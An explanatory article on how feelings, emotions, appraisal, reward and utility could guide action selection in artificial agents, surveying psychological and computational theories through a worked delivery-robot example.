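# Feelings and emotions as motivators of action selection in artificial agents

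## What do feeling, emotion, appraisal, reward and utility mean for an artificial agent?

Action selection is the process by which an agent chooses one of the actions open to it. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them for some purpose, such as a person, a warehouse robot or a program that books flights. Any agent with more than one possible action needs a way to rank them. Most AI designers provide this ranking by giving the agent a number to maximise. Since the 1960s, some researchers have tried to provide part of this ranking through signals that imitate feelings and emotions, which seem to serve this purpose in animals and people.

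An animal has to survive and to maximise something over its whole life, such as the number of its offspring. In *Cognition and Emotion*, Gros (2010) argued that no creature can directly compute how to do this in a complex world, especially when time is short. Gros proposed that emotions form a layer between the lifelong aim and immediate behaviour, and that they greatly reduce the range of policies the animal has to consider. The argument also applies to a machine with distant goals and little time, which is one reason to try giving such a machine emotions.

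Much work on emotion in machines has aims other than guiding the machine's actions, such as recognising a user's mood or giving a robot a friendly face. Gros set facial expressions aside, arguing that a synthetic emotion must help control behaviour to count as one. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines artificial emotion as building emotion states into a system's internal representations and decisions, and adds that this does not imply that the system feels anything in the way a human does.

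### A delivery robot at 20% battery

A delivery robot has a parcel on board and 20% of its battery left. It can deliver now or recharge first. If it delivers now, it has a 0.8 chance of arriving on time, which is worth 10, and a 0.2 chance of running out of battery on the way, in which case the delivery fails and the robot's owner loses 50. Recharging first guarantees a late delivery, which is worth 6.

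Decision theorists handle such a choice with utilities. A utility is a number that they give to each outcome so that preferred options have the higher expected number. The expected utility of an action *a* is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *P(o | a)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and *U(o)* is the utility of that outcome. In words: weight each outcome by its chance and add up. For the robot,

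$$EU(\text{deliver now})=0.8\times 10-0.2\times 50=-2,\qquad EU(\text{recharge})=6$$

and so it should recharge. The result is not close. With these stakes the chance of a flat battery would have to fall below 1 in 15 before delivering now became the better choice.

### Reward, value and prediction error

In the example, somebody gave the robot its probabilities and utilities. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for agents that start without them and learn by trying things. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), which reviews 52 papers that combine reinforcement learning with emotion, describes the usual framework. A state *s* is the agent's situation, for instance a 20% battery, a place on the map and a parcel on board. An action *a* is something the agent can do in that state. After the agent acts, the environment moves it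 to a new state *s′* with probability *T(s′ | s, a)*, and the agent receives a reward *r(s, a, s′)*, a number that scores this one step.

What the agent learns to maximise is the total over many steps. Its policy, π, is the rule that fixes how likely it is to take each action in each state. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent expects from it under that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

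Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less when it is below 1. The action value is the same total for an agent that begins with a particular action and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy could solve action selection by taking the action with the highest value in every state.

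Usually it has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent compares its old estimate with what a step has just shown. The gap is the temporal-difference prediction error, which measures how much better or worse the step went than the agent expected:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

The agent then moves its estimate a fraction α of the way, so that *Q(s, a)* becomes *Q(s, a)* + αδ.

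Suppose the robot has learned an action value of −2 for delivering now, and nothing follows the delivery, so the future term is zero. The error is 10 − (−2) = 12 when the parcel arrives and −50 − (−2) = −48 when the battery dies. With α at 0.1, a successful delivery raises the estimate from −2 to −0.8, and a dead battery lowers it from −2 to −6.8. Over many days the errors balance, since 0.8 × 12 equals 0.2 × 48, so the estimate stays close to −2, which is the expected utility, even though the robot was never given the probabilities.

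Reward and utility coincide here only because the story ends after one step. In general, a reward is a score for a single step and a utility is a score for an outcome, and a reinforcement learning agent may accept a poor reward now to get a high value later. Moerland and colleagues distinguish extrinsic reward, which depends on things in the outside world such as food, from intrinsic reward, which the agent derives from its own history and its model of the world, as in curiosity.

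### What the number −2 leaves out

The robot that compares −2 with 6 makes the right choice. But suppose another errand earns nothing and takes the robot through a toll gate that charges 2, so it also totals −2. The delivery risks a flat battery, which is unlikely and avoidable but would be a large loss. The toll is small but certain, and the robot can't lower it once it sets out. If a charging pad turns up halfway along the delivery route, that is a reason to reconsider the delivery but not the toll errand. Nobody could work that out from the two totals, which don't show what the trouble is, how likely it is or whether the robot can do anything about it.

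A planner that keeps its list of outcomes and probabilities can still inspect them after combining them into a single number, but a Q-learning robot that stores only the −2 has no such list to inspect. How much information is lost by using a single number therefore depends on what else the agent remembers. It is disputed whether a feeling could carry anything that a rich enough utility model could not.

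### Feelings, emotions and their objects

A fear that the battery will run out retains some of the information that the sum discards. It has cognitive content, because it is about the battery and represents it as likely to fail. The philosopher Aaron Sloman made this point to students by asking whether a goldfish could long for its mother. *Towards a grammar of emotions* (1982) answers that any creature with such a longing would need some representation of its mother, a belief that she is not nearby, the ability to represent being close to her, and a desire for that. By the same test, a robot that fears a flat battery needs some representation of the battery, an estimate that the charge may not last, and a goal that would fail if the charge ran out.

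An appraisal is an evaluation of an event against the agent's goals, for instance of how desirable, likely, controllable or blameworthy the event is. An emotion is the state that an appraisal produces. It has an object, and it changes what the agent is ready to do. Fear, for example, brings a readiness to avoid. Moerland and colleagues give the example of anger. An angry person has judged a situation harmful to their goals, holds somebody responsible and feels at least some power over the situation.

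Valence is how good or bad a state is for the agent, on a single scale. Of all these terms, it is the closest to a plain number such as −2. Psychologists who describe emotions along a few dimensions usually pair valence with arousal, the level of activation. Moerland and colleagues note that critics object that anger and disgust are hard to distinguish in such schemes.

For an artificial agent, a feeling can mean simply a signal, available when the agent chooses, of how good or bad its situation is for it. This definition does not require conscious experience. For example, a battery reading of 20% is only a measurement, but it becomes a feeling in this sense once a robot registers the charge as too little for the trip ahead and takes that into account when choosing what to do.

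Researchers do not agree on where feeling stops and emotion starts. In *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) point out that emotion has no generally accepted definition, and they cite a count of 150 psychological and philosophical theories. They use a working definition in which emotions are states such as joy, fear, pity and pride, normally reactions to something a person perceives, imagines or thinks of. Feelings are the subjective side of these states and are directed at whatever set them off. They propose that an artificial agent has emotions if it has internal states that play the causal roles emotions play in people. They do not claim that present agents experience emotions.

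Others order emotion and feeling differently. According to a summary by Moerland and colleagues, the neurologist Antonio Damasio held that emotions result from bodily sensations that mark events as beneficial or harmful, so something very like a feeling comes first. Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, a short note to an internet discussion group, distinguished having an emotion from feeling it, and thought that feeling it takes extra machinery with which the agent monitors itself. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, put feelings last, as a product of bodily arousal that the emotion has already caused. The order matters to a designer because a feeling that arises only after the agent has changed course cannot have caused the change.

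### Simon's interrupt mechanism

In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer simulations of thought had no development, no emotions and only one motive at a time. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, accepted this as a description of existing programs and developed a theory to address the last two defects. The theory was about people, and Simon explicitly set aside the question of what computers could do, but he built it entirely from parts a programmer would recognise.

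Simon assumed that the nervous system is a serial processor, which does only a few things at once, and that a hierarchy of goals controls it. To walk to the 1400 block, a person runs one routine for walking a block and another for crossing an intersection, and the walking routine calls a routine for single steps. Left alone, such a system pursues a single goal, but Simon showed that it can serve many motives without emotion. It can drop a goal once the result is good enough or it has spent too long on it, and it can hold other goals in a queue. It can also test one action against several criteria. For example, a man may want his dinner cooked, legally obtained and eaten in a dinner jacket.

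Queuing works when the goals together take up only a small part of the available time and each arises early enough to be met. Hunger, for example, has to begin while there is still time to find food. When a need cannot wait its turn, the system requires an interrupt mechanism, for which Simon gave two requirements. Some process must monitor for urgent needs almost continuously alongside the main task, and it must be able to set the current program aside when one appears. The person may resume the program afterwards or abandon it. The triggers are sudden events in the surroundings, bodily needs that have passed a threshold, and alarming associations in memory.

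Simon proposed that this mechanism is emotion. A sudden loud noise replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the body and produces a feeling. Simon focused on the replacement of goals and largely ignored the other two effects. In support, he cited evidence that animals still display normal emotional behaviour after extensive damage to the nerve connections behind bodily arousal. He also insisted that emotion more often interrupts behaviour than disrupts it. For example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and carries out an elaborate and useful routine. Emotion disrupts behaviour when the stimulus is so intense and persistent that it keeps interrupting the response to it.

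Simon's theory implies that emotion should fade with practice, which one can check against ordinary experience. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled rider manages both and shows less emotion. This example is only suggestive, since Simon ran no experiment. He did point to EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning and could interrupt its work when a new syllable appeared. EPAM is good evidence that interruption is easy to build, but much weaker evidence that interruption is emotion. Simon himself doubted that his theory covered the intense emotion of someone listening to music.

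In the delivery robot, a monitor tracks the battery charge while the robot follows its route. When the charge falls below a threshold, the monitor suspends the delivery and starts a search for a charger. The monitor's signal is already a feeling in the thin sense of the word, although Simon kept that word for what comes after the signal.

### Why Sloman and Croucher expected emotional robots

Fourteen years later, Sloman and Monica Croucher applied the argument to robots in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981). They described emotions as complex processes that arise from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When an agent sees or imagines that one of its motives has been satisfied or frustrated, this can disturb the processes that its other motives have started. On this view, understanding an emotion requires studying how the whole mind is organized, including what motives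 it contains and how they compete.

*Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), a survey of emotion theories for video game characters, lists the conditions that, according to Sloman's work, make such disturbances likely: many motives, often inconsistent with one another; limited speed; missing or false beliefs about the world; and needs that differ in urgency. Any robot that works outside a laboratory faces all of these conditions. The psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) placed both papers in a line of "conflict" theories, in which emotions accompany interruptions and discrepancies among several goals, and included their own theory in that line.

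*What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) restates the claim of Sloman and Croucher's 1981 paper that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs certain mechanisms to be intelligent, and that these mechanisms make emotional states possible. One example is a fast and rather stupid alarm that can interrupt slower, more careful processes. The 1981 paper's title led many readers to think it meant that intelligence requires emotions, a misunderstanding Sloman spent some effort correcting. That conclusion does not follow, because a side effect of a necessary mechanism need not itself be necessary. Simon treats the interruption itself as the emotion and considers it useful, whereas Sloman and Croucher treat emotional states as something the mechanisms can produce, whether or not those states are useful.

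Sloman also objected to the word "emotion" itself. If it covers every goal and preference, the claim that intelligent agents need emotions is trivially true, because an agent without preferences could not choose between options. If it means that one process disrupts another, the claim is false, because disruption often interferes with sensible action. A designer who wants feelings to guide a robot needs a definition between these two. The delivery robot already chooses the charger by comparing −2 with 6, so a fear signal about its battery would be useful only if it improved on that comparison or replaced it when the robot had no time to make it.

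## How does appraisal turn an event into an emotion?

Supporters of two football teams watch the same World Cup final, but the winners' supporters are elated and the losers' are devastated. Ortony, Clore and Collins use this example in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* to argue that an emotion depends on how a person construes an event. All appraisal theorists start from that idea, but they disagree about which evaluations matter, whether people make them in a fixed order, and how much thought they take. A designer who wants a robot to fear a flat battery has to answer the same questions, because the answers determine what the robot must compute before it can be afraid.

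### Arnold and Lazarus

The psychologist Magda Arnold gave appraisal its modern meaning in 1960. According to *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…* (Kappas, 2006), Arnold used the word for two processes that work together. The first is a quick, direct and intuitive evaluation that relies on evolutionarily old parts of the brain and does not at first require the person to recognise the object. The second is conscious and distinguishes one emotion from another. Somebody who jumps back from a thin shape on a path, and a moment later sees that it is a garden hose, goes through both. *Arnold’s theory of emotion in historical perspective* (Reisenzein, 2006) places Arnold in a tradition that began with the philosopher Franz Brentano, and gives Richard Lazarus most of the credit for making the appraisal approach popular.

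Lazarus came to appraisal through research on stress. In *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, Lazarus (1993) recalls experiments of the 1950s in which the same stressful conditions made some people perform worse and others better, and had no clear effect on the rest. To explain these differences, the experimenters had to look at each person's goals and beliefs.

Lazarus came to divide appraisal into two groups of evaluations. In primary appraisal, a person evaluates whether an event is relevant to one of their goals, whether it helps or harms that goal, and what part of the self is at stake, such as self-esteem. If the event is not relevant to any goal, there is no emotion. In secondary appraisal, the person evaluates what they can do about the event, who deserves blame or credit for it, and whether things are likely to get better.

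Together these evaluations make up one of what Lazarus called the 15 core relational themes, each of which sums up how the person stands in relation to the world. Fright is about an immediate physical danger, and anxiety about an uncertain threat. Sadness is about a loss that nobody can undo, guilt about having broken a moral rule, and relief about a distressing condition that has improved or gone away. Anger is about a demeaning offence against oneself or one's own. A new appraisal can end the emotion. If someone decides that a spouse's cutting remark came from illness or trouble at work, they no longer see an offence to be angry about.

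### Scherer's ordered checks

The psychologist Klaus Scherer added the idea that appraisals happen in order. *Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, a textbook chapter, describes four checks in his component process model. The first, relevance, covers whether the event is new, pleasant in itself, and relevant to a goal. The second, implications, covers the event's cause, its likely results, how far it departs from what the person expected, and how urgent it is. The third, coping potential, covers how far anyone can control the event, how much power the person has over it, and how well they could adjust if they had none. The fourth, normative significance, compares the event with the person's own standards and those of other people.

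Suppose the delivery robot hears a grinding noise from one of its wheels. The noise is new, and it matters because the robot needs the wheel. The likely cause is grit, and the wheel may lock within minutes. The robot can't remove the grit, but it can slow down. It is also passing a hospital, where its owner wants it to be quiet. After the relevance check, the robot has registered only that something is wrong. Whether that becomes fear, anger or shame depends on the later checks, so in Scherer's model an emotion can change while it is still forming. Checking relevance first could also save the robot some work. If a door slams and the noise has nothing to do with the delivery, the robot can skip the remaining checks.

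Lazarus objected that searching through checks one after another implies conscious deliberation. But according to *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface* (2026), appraisals in Scherer's model come before any conscious feeling, and naming the emotion is optional. The objection matters even less for a robot, since a program can run through a list of checks in milliseconds.

### The OCC scheme

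Programmers mostly chose a different theory, called OCC after Ortony, Clore and Collins. They published it as a book in 1988, and the second edition distinguishes 24 types of emotion. Ortony and colleagues sort these by what the person is attending to. People evaluate events against their goals, actions against their standards, and objects against their tastes.

The emotion types form a tree. On the branch for events, an undesirable event that has happened causes distress, and one that may still happen causes fear. If the feared event does not happen, relief follows. On the branch for actions, someone else's blameworthy act causes reproach, while one's own causes shame or guilt. Anger belongs to both branches because it combines reproach for an act with distress at its consequences. The table gives the conditions for seven emotions, with a delivery robot example for each.

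| Emotion | Effect on the agent's goals | State of the event | Responsibility | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | good | has happened | any | the parcel arrives on time |
| Distress | bad | has happened | any | the battery dies on the way |
| Hope | good | may happen | any | a charging pad ahead may be free |
| Fear | bad | may happen | any | the battery may not last |
| Relief | bad | seemed likely, did not happen | any | the robot arrives with 1% left |
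| Anger | bad | has happened | another agent, who is to blame | someone unplugs the charger to charge a phone |
| Guilt | any | has happened | the agent itself, which is to blame | the robot skips a charge that its owner ordered |

Ortony and colleagues define each type of emotion by the conditions that produce it and treat the everyday word as a rough label. They use "fear", for example, for a negative feeling of any strength, from slight worry upwards, about an undesirable event that the person envisages. These conditions translate easily into if-then rules, and the researchers wanted a model that a computer could run. Their book does not explain how an agent comes to construe a situation one way rather than another.

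### A colleague blocks the charger

The robot returns to the depot with 20% charge and finds that a colleague who loads parcels there has left a trolley in front of the charger. Depot staff are supposed to keep chargers clear.

In the OCC scheme, the robot's emotion depends on what it attends to. The robot is distressed about the delay, an undesirable event that has happened, and afraid of a flat battery, an undesirable event that may follow. It also feels reproach toward the colleague for breaking a standard, and reproach combined with distress produces anger.

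Lazarus's conditions for anger are stricter. The blockage has to matter to the robot's goals and harm them, somebody who could have acted otherwise has to be responsible, and the harm has to injure the robot's self-esteem. A delivery robot has no self-esteem, so it can't meet the last condition. The closest match among Lazarus's themes is anxiety, since the robot faces an uncertain threat to its continued running. The same trolley therefore makes the robot angry under one theory and anxious under the other. If angry robots push and anxious robots look for another charger, the choice of theory changes what the robot does.

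Lazarus's theory and the OCC tree also differ on coping. Lazarus holds that a person becomes angry more readily if they believe an attack would succeed, so a robot with self-esteem and a strong motor would be angrier than one that could not move the trolley. The OCC tree has no branch for what the agent can do about an event, so both robots would have the same type of emotion.

If the colleague fainted while pushing the trolley, nobody is to blame, and neither theory predicts anger at the colleague. But neither explains how the robot should find out whether the colleague could have refrained. In *Computational Models of Emotion*, Marsella, Gratch and Petta use blame as their example of a step that theorists rarely spell out but programmers have to.

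### What a feeling is about

Appraisal gives a feeling its cognitive content by determining the feeling's object and what the feeling represents that object as. Philosophers call the latter the formal object. Fear represents the battery as a threat, sadness represents it as a loss, and anger represents what a colleague did to it as an offence. In an OCC program, the object is the event or action that satisfies the rule, and the rule's conditions determine what the feeling represents it as.

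Identifying the object correctly matters because the same affect can attach to different things. Ortony and colleagues describe someone who has a mild positive feeling while judging a stranger. The person experiences the feeling as liking if they are attending to the stranger, but as confidence in their judgement if they are attending to the judgement itself.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of state has this content. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum held that emotions are judgements. On Nussbaum's version, to fear for the battery is to accept that something important to one's own life is in danger. This explains why evidence can end an emotion. A robot that learns its gauge is faulty and its battery full should stop being afraid. The view has trouble explaining the airline passenger who sincerely believes that flying is safe and is terrified anyway. If fear is a judgement, the passenger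 holds contradictory beliefs, though a defender can reply that people often do.

Ronald de Sousa and Christine Tappolet compared emotions to perceptions of value. A plane can seem dangerous to a passenger who knows that it is safe, just as a stick half under water looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. The comparison explains the passenger's fear better, but it too has a weakness, because we can sensibly ask people for their reasons for being angry but not for their reasons for seeing a color.

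William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of the bodily changes that follow when a person perceives something exciting. Ortony and colleagues object that bodily signs are a poor way to tell emotions apart. An uncomfortable warmth may come with anger or with embarrassment, and mild irritation may involve no warmth at all. James's defenders could say that mild emotions involve changes too slight to notice, but then it is hard to see how a person feels those changes. A racing heart is also not, by itself, about a battery or anything else, so the emotion's content has to come from the perception that set the heart racing.

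For a robot, these are three different designs. If fear is a judgement, it would be an entry in the robot's model of the world and would disappear when the planner revised its estimates. If fear is a perception, it would come from a separate detector, which may keep signalling danger after the planner has calculated that there is none. A Jamesian robot would need sensors for changes in its own state, such as a motor speeding up, and would register fear only after those changes had begun. Arnold's theory allows both a detector and a judgement, because it includes an intuitive appraisal and a reflective one.

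### Experiments that change the appraisal

If appraisal causes emotion, changing how people appraise an event should change their emotion even when the event stays the same. In the 1960s, Lazarus and colleagues tested this with unpleasant films. One showed a rite of passage among the Arunta people of Australia in which men cut the genitals of adolescent boys. Another, a safety film for woodworkers, showed a circular saw driving a board through a man and killing him.

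Before the film, viewers heard one of several recorded passages. Some passages denied the harm, for instance by saying that the accidents were staged. Others encouraged distance by describing the ritual as an interesting anthropological study. A threatening passage stressed pain and infection. A control group heard nothing that would influence their view. The experimenters periodically asked viewers how distressed they were and recorded their heart rate and skin conductance throughout. Compared with the control group, denial and distance markedly lowered reported distress and bodily reactions, and the threatening passage raised them.

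This is strong evidence that appraisal affects how much stress people feel, because the pictures were identical and only the interpretation differed. It is weaker evidence about which emotion they feel, because heart rate and skin conductance rise in fear, anger and disgust. We therefore can't use the films to choose between, for example, Lazarus's and OCC's conditions for anger.

Other researchers have looked for the separate evaluations. *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds* (2013) reports that appraisals predict the words people choose for their emotions. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* looks for Scherer's checks in electrical recordings of the brain and the facial muscles. Unlike reports from memory, such recordings are fast enough to follow a sequence of steps.

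Scherer and Fontaine, in *Driving the emotion process*, analysed which appraisals go together in GRID, a project on what people take emotion words to mean. Valence was the dominant factor, and after removing its influence they found six more: novelty, ability to cope, familiarity, relevance to goals, violation of norms, and whether oneself or someone else was the cause. A designer could therefore capture a large part of what distinguishes emotions with a single scale from good to bad, but would lose the sort of information the delivery robot lost when it reduced each option to one number. However, the result concerns the meaning of words, and people may share wrong beliefs about anger.

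A more basic complaint is that appraisal theory is circular. Ortony and colleagues write that people who are afraid always envisage something bad happening. If that is part of what "afraid" means, no experiment could refute it, and a researcher who infers the appraisal from the fear cannot then use the appraisal to explain the fear. The film studies avoid this problem because the experimenters set the appraisal before they measured anything. Experiments could also refute some of the theories' claims. For example, Lazarus held that people do not get angry at someone who could not have acted otherwise, whereas the older frustration-aggression hypothesis allows anger without blame. Lazarus conceded that research had not yet settled the matter.

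### Zajonc's objection

In 1980 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people can like or dislike a thing before they know what it is. William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular shapes too briefly for viewers to recognise them afterwards. When asked to choose between one of these shapes and a new one, the viewers still tended to prefer the one they had seen. Zajonc reasoned that if a preference does not depend on recognition, affect can precede cognition.

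The usual reply is that appraisal never had to involve such demanding cognition. Arnold's first appraisal did not require recognition either. *Anxiety from a Phylogenetic Perspective* quotes Scherer as saying that rudimentary checks for novelty, pleasantness and need are "hard-wired", so even simple animals without a neocortex could carry them out. Lazarus at first gave conscious appraisal more weight, as Kappas points out, but by 1993 he wrote that appraisal may often be unconscious and involuntary.

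The reply works, but it makes "appraisal" cover everything from a reflex to a considered judgement. The experiment is also limited, because preferring one shape to another involves little more than valence. Being angry with the colleague in the depot requires somehow representing the colleague, the trolley and the rule about chargers. A robot could well have both a fast detector that registers only good or bad and a slower process that works out what is bad and who caused it.

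### Constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reject the assumption that fear, anger and other emotions are natural kinds, each with its own machinery in the brain. *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012), which Barrett co-authored, proposes instead that the brain continuously represents the state of the body as a feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less aroused, called core affect. The brain then makes sense of that feeling by drawing on past experience, with help from attention and from words such as "anger". A person may experience a pounding heart as fear, excitement or a symptom of illness, depending on the situation and on what they have learned.

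Lindquist and colleagues pooled brain-imaging studies to test whether each emotion has its own place in the brain. If so, each emotion should activate some region that no other emotion activates. The article's *Supplementary Materials* list 240 comparisons from 91 studies of healthy adults, published between 1993 and 2007. Each comparison was between a neutral condition and anger, sadness, fear, disgust or happiness.

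They found that every brain region active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. The amygdala, which many researchers had regarded as the seat of fear, was more often active both when people looked at frightened faces and when they felt disgust. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that different emotion categories share a neural basis.

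Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. Brain scanners are slow and coarse, and may miss small circuits. Their hypothesis was also easier to satisfy, since it required only that regions be active across several emotions. Two emotions could also use the same regions in different patterns. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes a later meta-analysis that used a multivariate method, which can analyze many regions together, and produced a summary map for each emotion.

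In any case, the result is little evidence against appraisal theory. Lindquist and colleagues set appraisal models aside because few researchers had studied them in the brain, and Scherer's model doesn't require a brain region dedicated to fear. In his model, fear and anger both require checks of relevance and implications, so they would be expected to share much of their neural machinery. The main disagreement is about what causes an emotion. Most appraisal theorists hold that evaluations such as blame produce it. Barrett and colleagues hold that a general process of categorisation produces it, and that appraisals describe features of the resulting experience. A designer who follows appraisal theory would have the robot compute blame first and derive anger from it. One who follows Barrett would give the robot a rough signal of valence and arousal, and a learned classifier that interprets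 the signal in context.

### Emotions as stages of a control loop

*Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (Jin, 2026) proposes that a designer need not build the checks, because any agent that pursues goals in a changing world already performs them. Jin starts from Soar, an early-1980s architecture for problem-solving programs. When Soar cannot determine what to do next, it registers an impasse, opens a separate workspace to search for an action, and stores the solution as a new rule. Jin calls detecting the impasse "surprise", searching for an action "nervousness", and storing the rule "relief".

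In the general version, an agent has a target for each goal and a policy for reaching it, and compares each outcome with the target. If the outcome is worse, the agent tries up to a fixed number of new actions. If none works, it lowers the target and tries again, and after enough failures it gives up the goal. Settling for a lower target is sadness, and giving up the goal is grief. If the outcome is better than the target, trying to reach that level again is excitement, and succeeding is joy.

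Most of Scherer's checks then correspond to steps in the loop. Comparing the outcome with the target covers the novelty and relevance checks. To choose a remedy, the agent must find the cause, predict what each action would lead to and work out which actions it can take. Its other goals replace norms, since a remedy for one problem may interfere with those goals.

The proposal is attractive for robots because it ties each emotion to something the program is already doing, but some of the labels fit badly. Jin describes anger as the search for an aggressive action against an external cause. This leaves out blame, so the robot could be just as angry if the trolley had rolled in front of the charger by itself. Jin also defines relief as coming when the agent updates its policy. If the colleague comes back and moves the trolley, the robot has nothing new to learn, so the definition doesn't apply,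 even though relief is the obvious word for the robot's state.

Jin offers no experiment, but a programmer could run one by giving two robots the same control loop and adding to only one the module that Jin says recognises these patterns as emotions. If both robots then made the same choices, the module would be labelling the robot's emotions without helping it act.

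## How do emotions lead people to act?

Psychologists have given four main accounts of how an emotion leads to an action, and programmers have borrowed from all of them. An emotion may prepare a person for one kind of action. It may influence a choice through the feelings the person expects to have later, or through the feelings they have while choosing. Or the action may come from an ordinary decision in which a great deal is at stake.

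### Readiness to act

The psychologist Nico Frijda held that emotions differ mainly in what they make a person ready to do. According to *Impulsive action* (Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld, 2014), a person appraises an event within a fraction of a second as good or bad for something they care about. The appraisal changes their action readiness, which is actual preparation of attention, muscles and skills, not just a mental picture of a better situation. This prepares the person to change their relation to the object of the emotion, for example by avoiding it in fear, opposing it in anger or submitting to it in awe. Readiness for one such kind of action is called an action tendency.

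An action tendency leaves the exact movement open. A frightened person can run, hide behind a barrier or throw something in the path of the threat. Usually without deliberating, the person picks an action that serves the aim of staying safe and that the surroundings allow. A robot that feared running out of battery would be ready to save charge, and whether it slowed down or turned back would depend on conditions in the street.

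Frijda also held that emotions have control precedence, meaning that an action tendency takes priority over other actions, persists until it achieves its aim and resumes after interruptions. For example, someone may keep reproaching an opponent who has already apologised. Simon's interrupt mechanism gives control to a new goal, and control precedence keeps that goal in control. When people rate these features of control precedence for a past incident, the sum of the ratings correlates with how intense they say the emotion was.

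One event often produces several tendencies to act. The smell of roast lamb may arouse desire while the thought of the animal arouses aversion. In a diary study that Frijda and colleagues cite, 31% of the emotions people reported were mixtures of this kind. The tendencies have to interact because they compete for the same body and attention. An animal both attracted to and repelled by a place may stop halfway there. Frijda and colleagues explain much of self-control in this way, with fear of retaliation restraining anger and no need for a separate faculty of reason.

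*Clarifying the Role of Negative Emotions in the Origin and Control* argues that Frijda's framework leaves unclear how a person overrides an impulse. A programmer would have to fill this gap, because a robot with two conflicting tendencies needs a rule for choosing between them. Frijda and colleagues suggest that the choice can depend on which tendency is expected to bring more benefit. But an agent that compares benefits in this way is close to maximising utility.

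### Choosing by expected feelings

Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Decision Affect Theory*, proposed that people choose by predicting how they will feel afterwards. In their experiments, people rated their feelings about the results of gambles for money. The feeling did not depend on the amount alone. Unexpected results had a stronger effect than expected ones, and any result felt worse if the result that had not occurred was better. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, A and B, the theory gives the feeling after A as

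$$R_A=J\big[u_A+d(u_A-u_B)(1-s_A)\big]$$

Here *u* is the utility of an outcome and *s*ₐ is how likely the person thought A was. The function *d* gives the elation or disappointment that comes from comparing the two outcomes, and *J* converts the total into a rating. The factor 1 − *s*ₐ measures surprise, so the comparison has no effect when A was certain. To choose, a person weights the feeling after each outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total.

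The delivery robot had a 0.8 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing 50. If *d* and *J* leave numbers unchanged, the comparison adds 60 × 0.2 = 12 to the feeling after a success and subtracts 60 × 0.8 = 48 from the feeling after a failure. These changes of +12 and −48 are the Q-learning robot's prediction errors. They average to zero when weighted by their probabilities, so the expected feeling equals the expected utility of −2.

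The two theories can predict different choices when disappointment is stronger than elation. If elation counts half as much, a success feels like 16 and a failure like −98, and the average is −6.8. The robot would still recharge, since recharging is worth 6. But if recharging were worth −4, a robot that maximised utility would deliver and one that anticipated its feelings would recharge.

*How Emotion Shapes Behavior* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2007) argued that full conscious emotions develop too slowly to guide most behaviour directly. It proposed that they serve mainly as feedback, and that people learn to act on the emotions they anticipate. Someone who feels guilty after hurting a friend goes over what happened and learns from it. The next time, a quick twinge of bad feeling acts as a warning, and they behave better to avoid the guilt. A machine designed this way would use emotion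 more to learn from its actions than to control them directly.

Their evidence includes experiments in which people believed that a pill had frozen their mood. Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini (1984) found that sad people were more helpful than others, but not if they thought their mood was fixed. If sadness simply pushed people towards helping, the belief about the pill should have made no difference. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips (2001) found a similar pattern for anger. People who believed that venting would make them feel better were more aggressive, but not after taking the supposed mood-freezing pill.

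These experiments are good evidence that people sometimes act on an emotion to change it. They are weaker evidence about someone leaping out of the way of a car, who has no time to consider their future mood. Baumeister and colleagues attribute such reactions to fast, automatic affect rather than full emotion. This is reasonable, but their argument against direct causation then covers only part of what Frijda would call emotional action.

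### Feelings at the moment of choice

A person deciding whether to have an operation may expect to feel relieved afterwards but still feel dread now. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that the present dread affects the decision in its own right and often prevails when it conflicts with a calm assessment. Such feelings respond strongly to how vivid and near a danger is, but only weakly to its probability.

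Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid various hypothetical risks. To avoid losing $20, the typical answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. Once a shock was possible, people seemed to care little about how likely it was. A robot with this kind of fear would sacrifice nearly as much to avoid a 1% risk of a flat battery as a 99% risk, even though it could calculate that the second was 99 times as likely.

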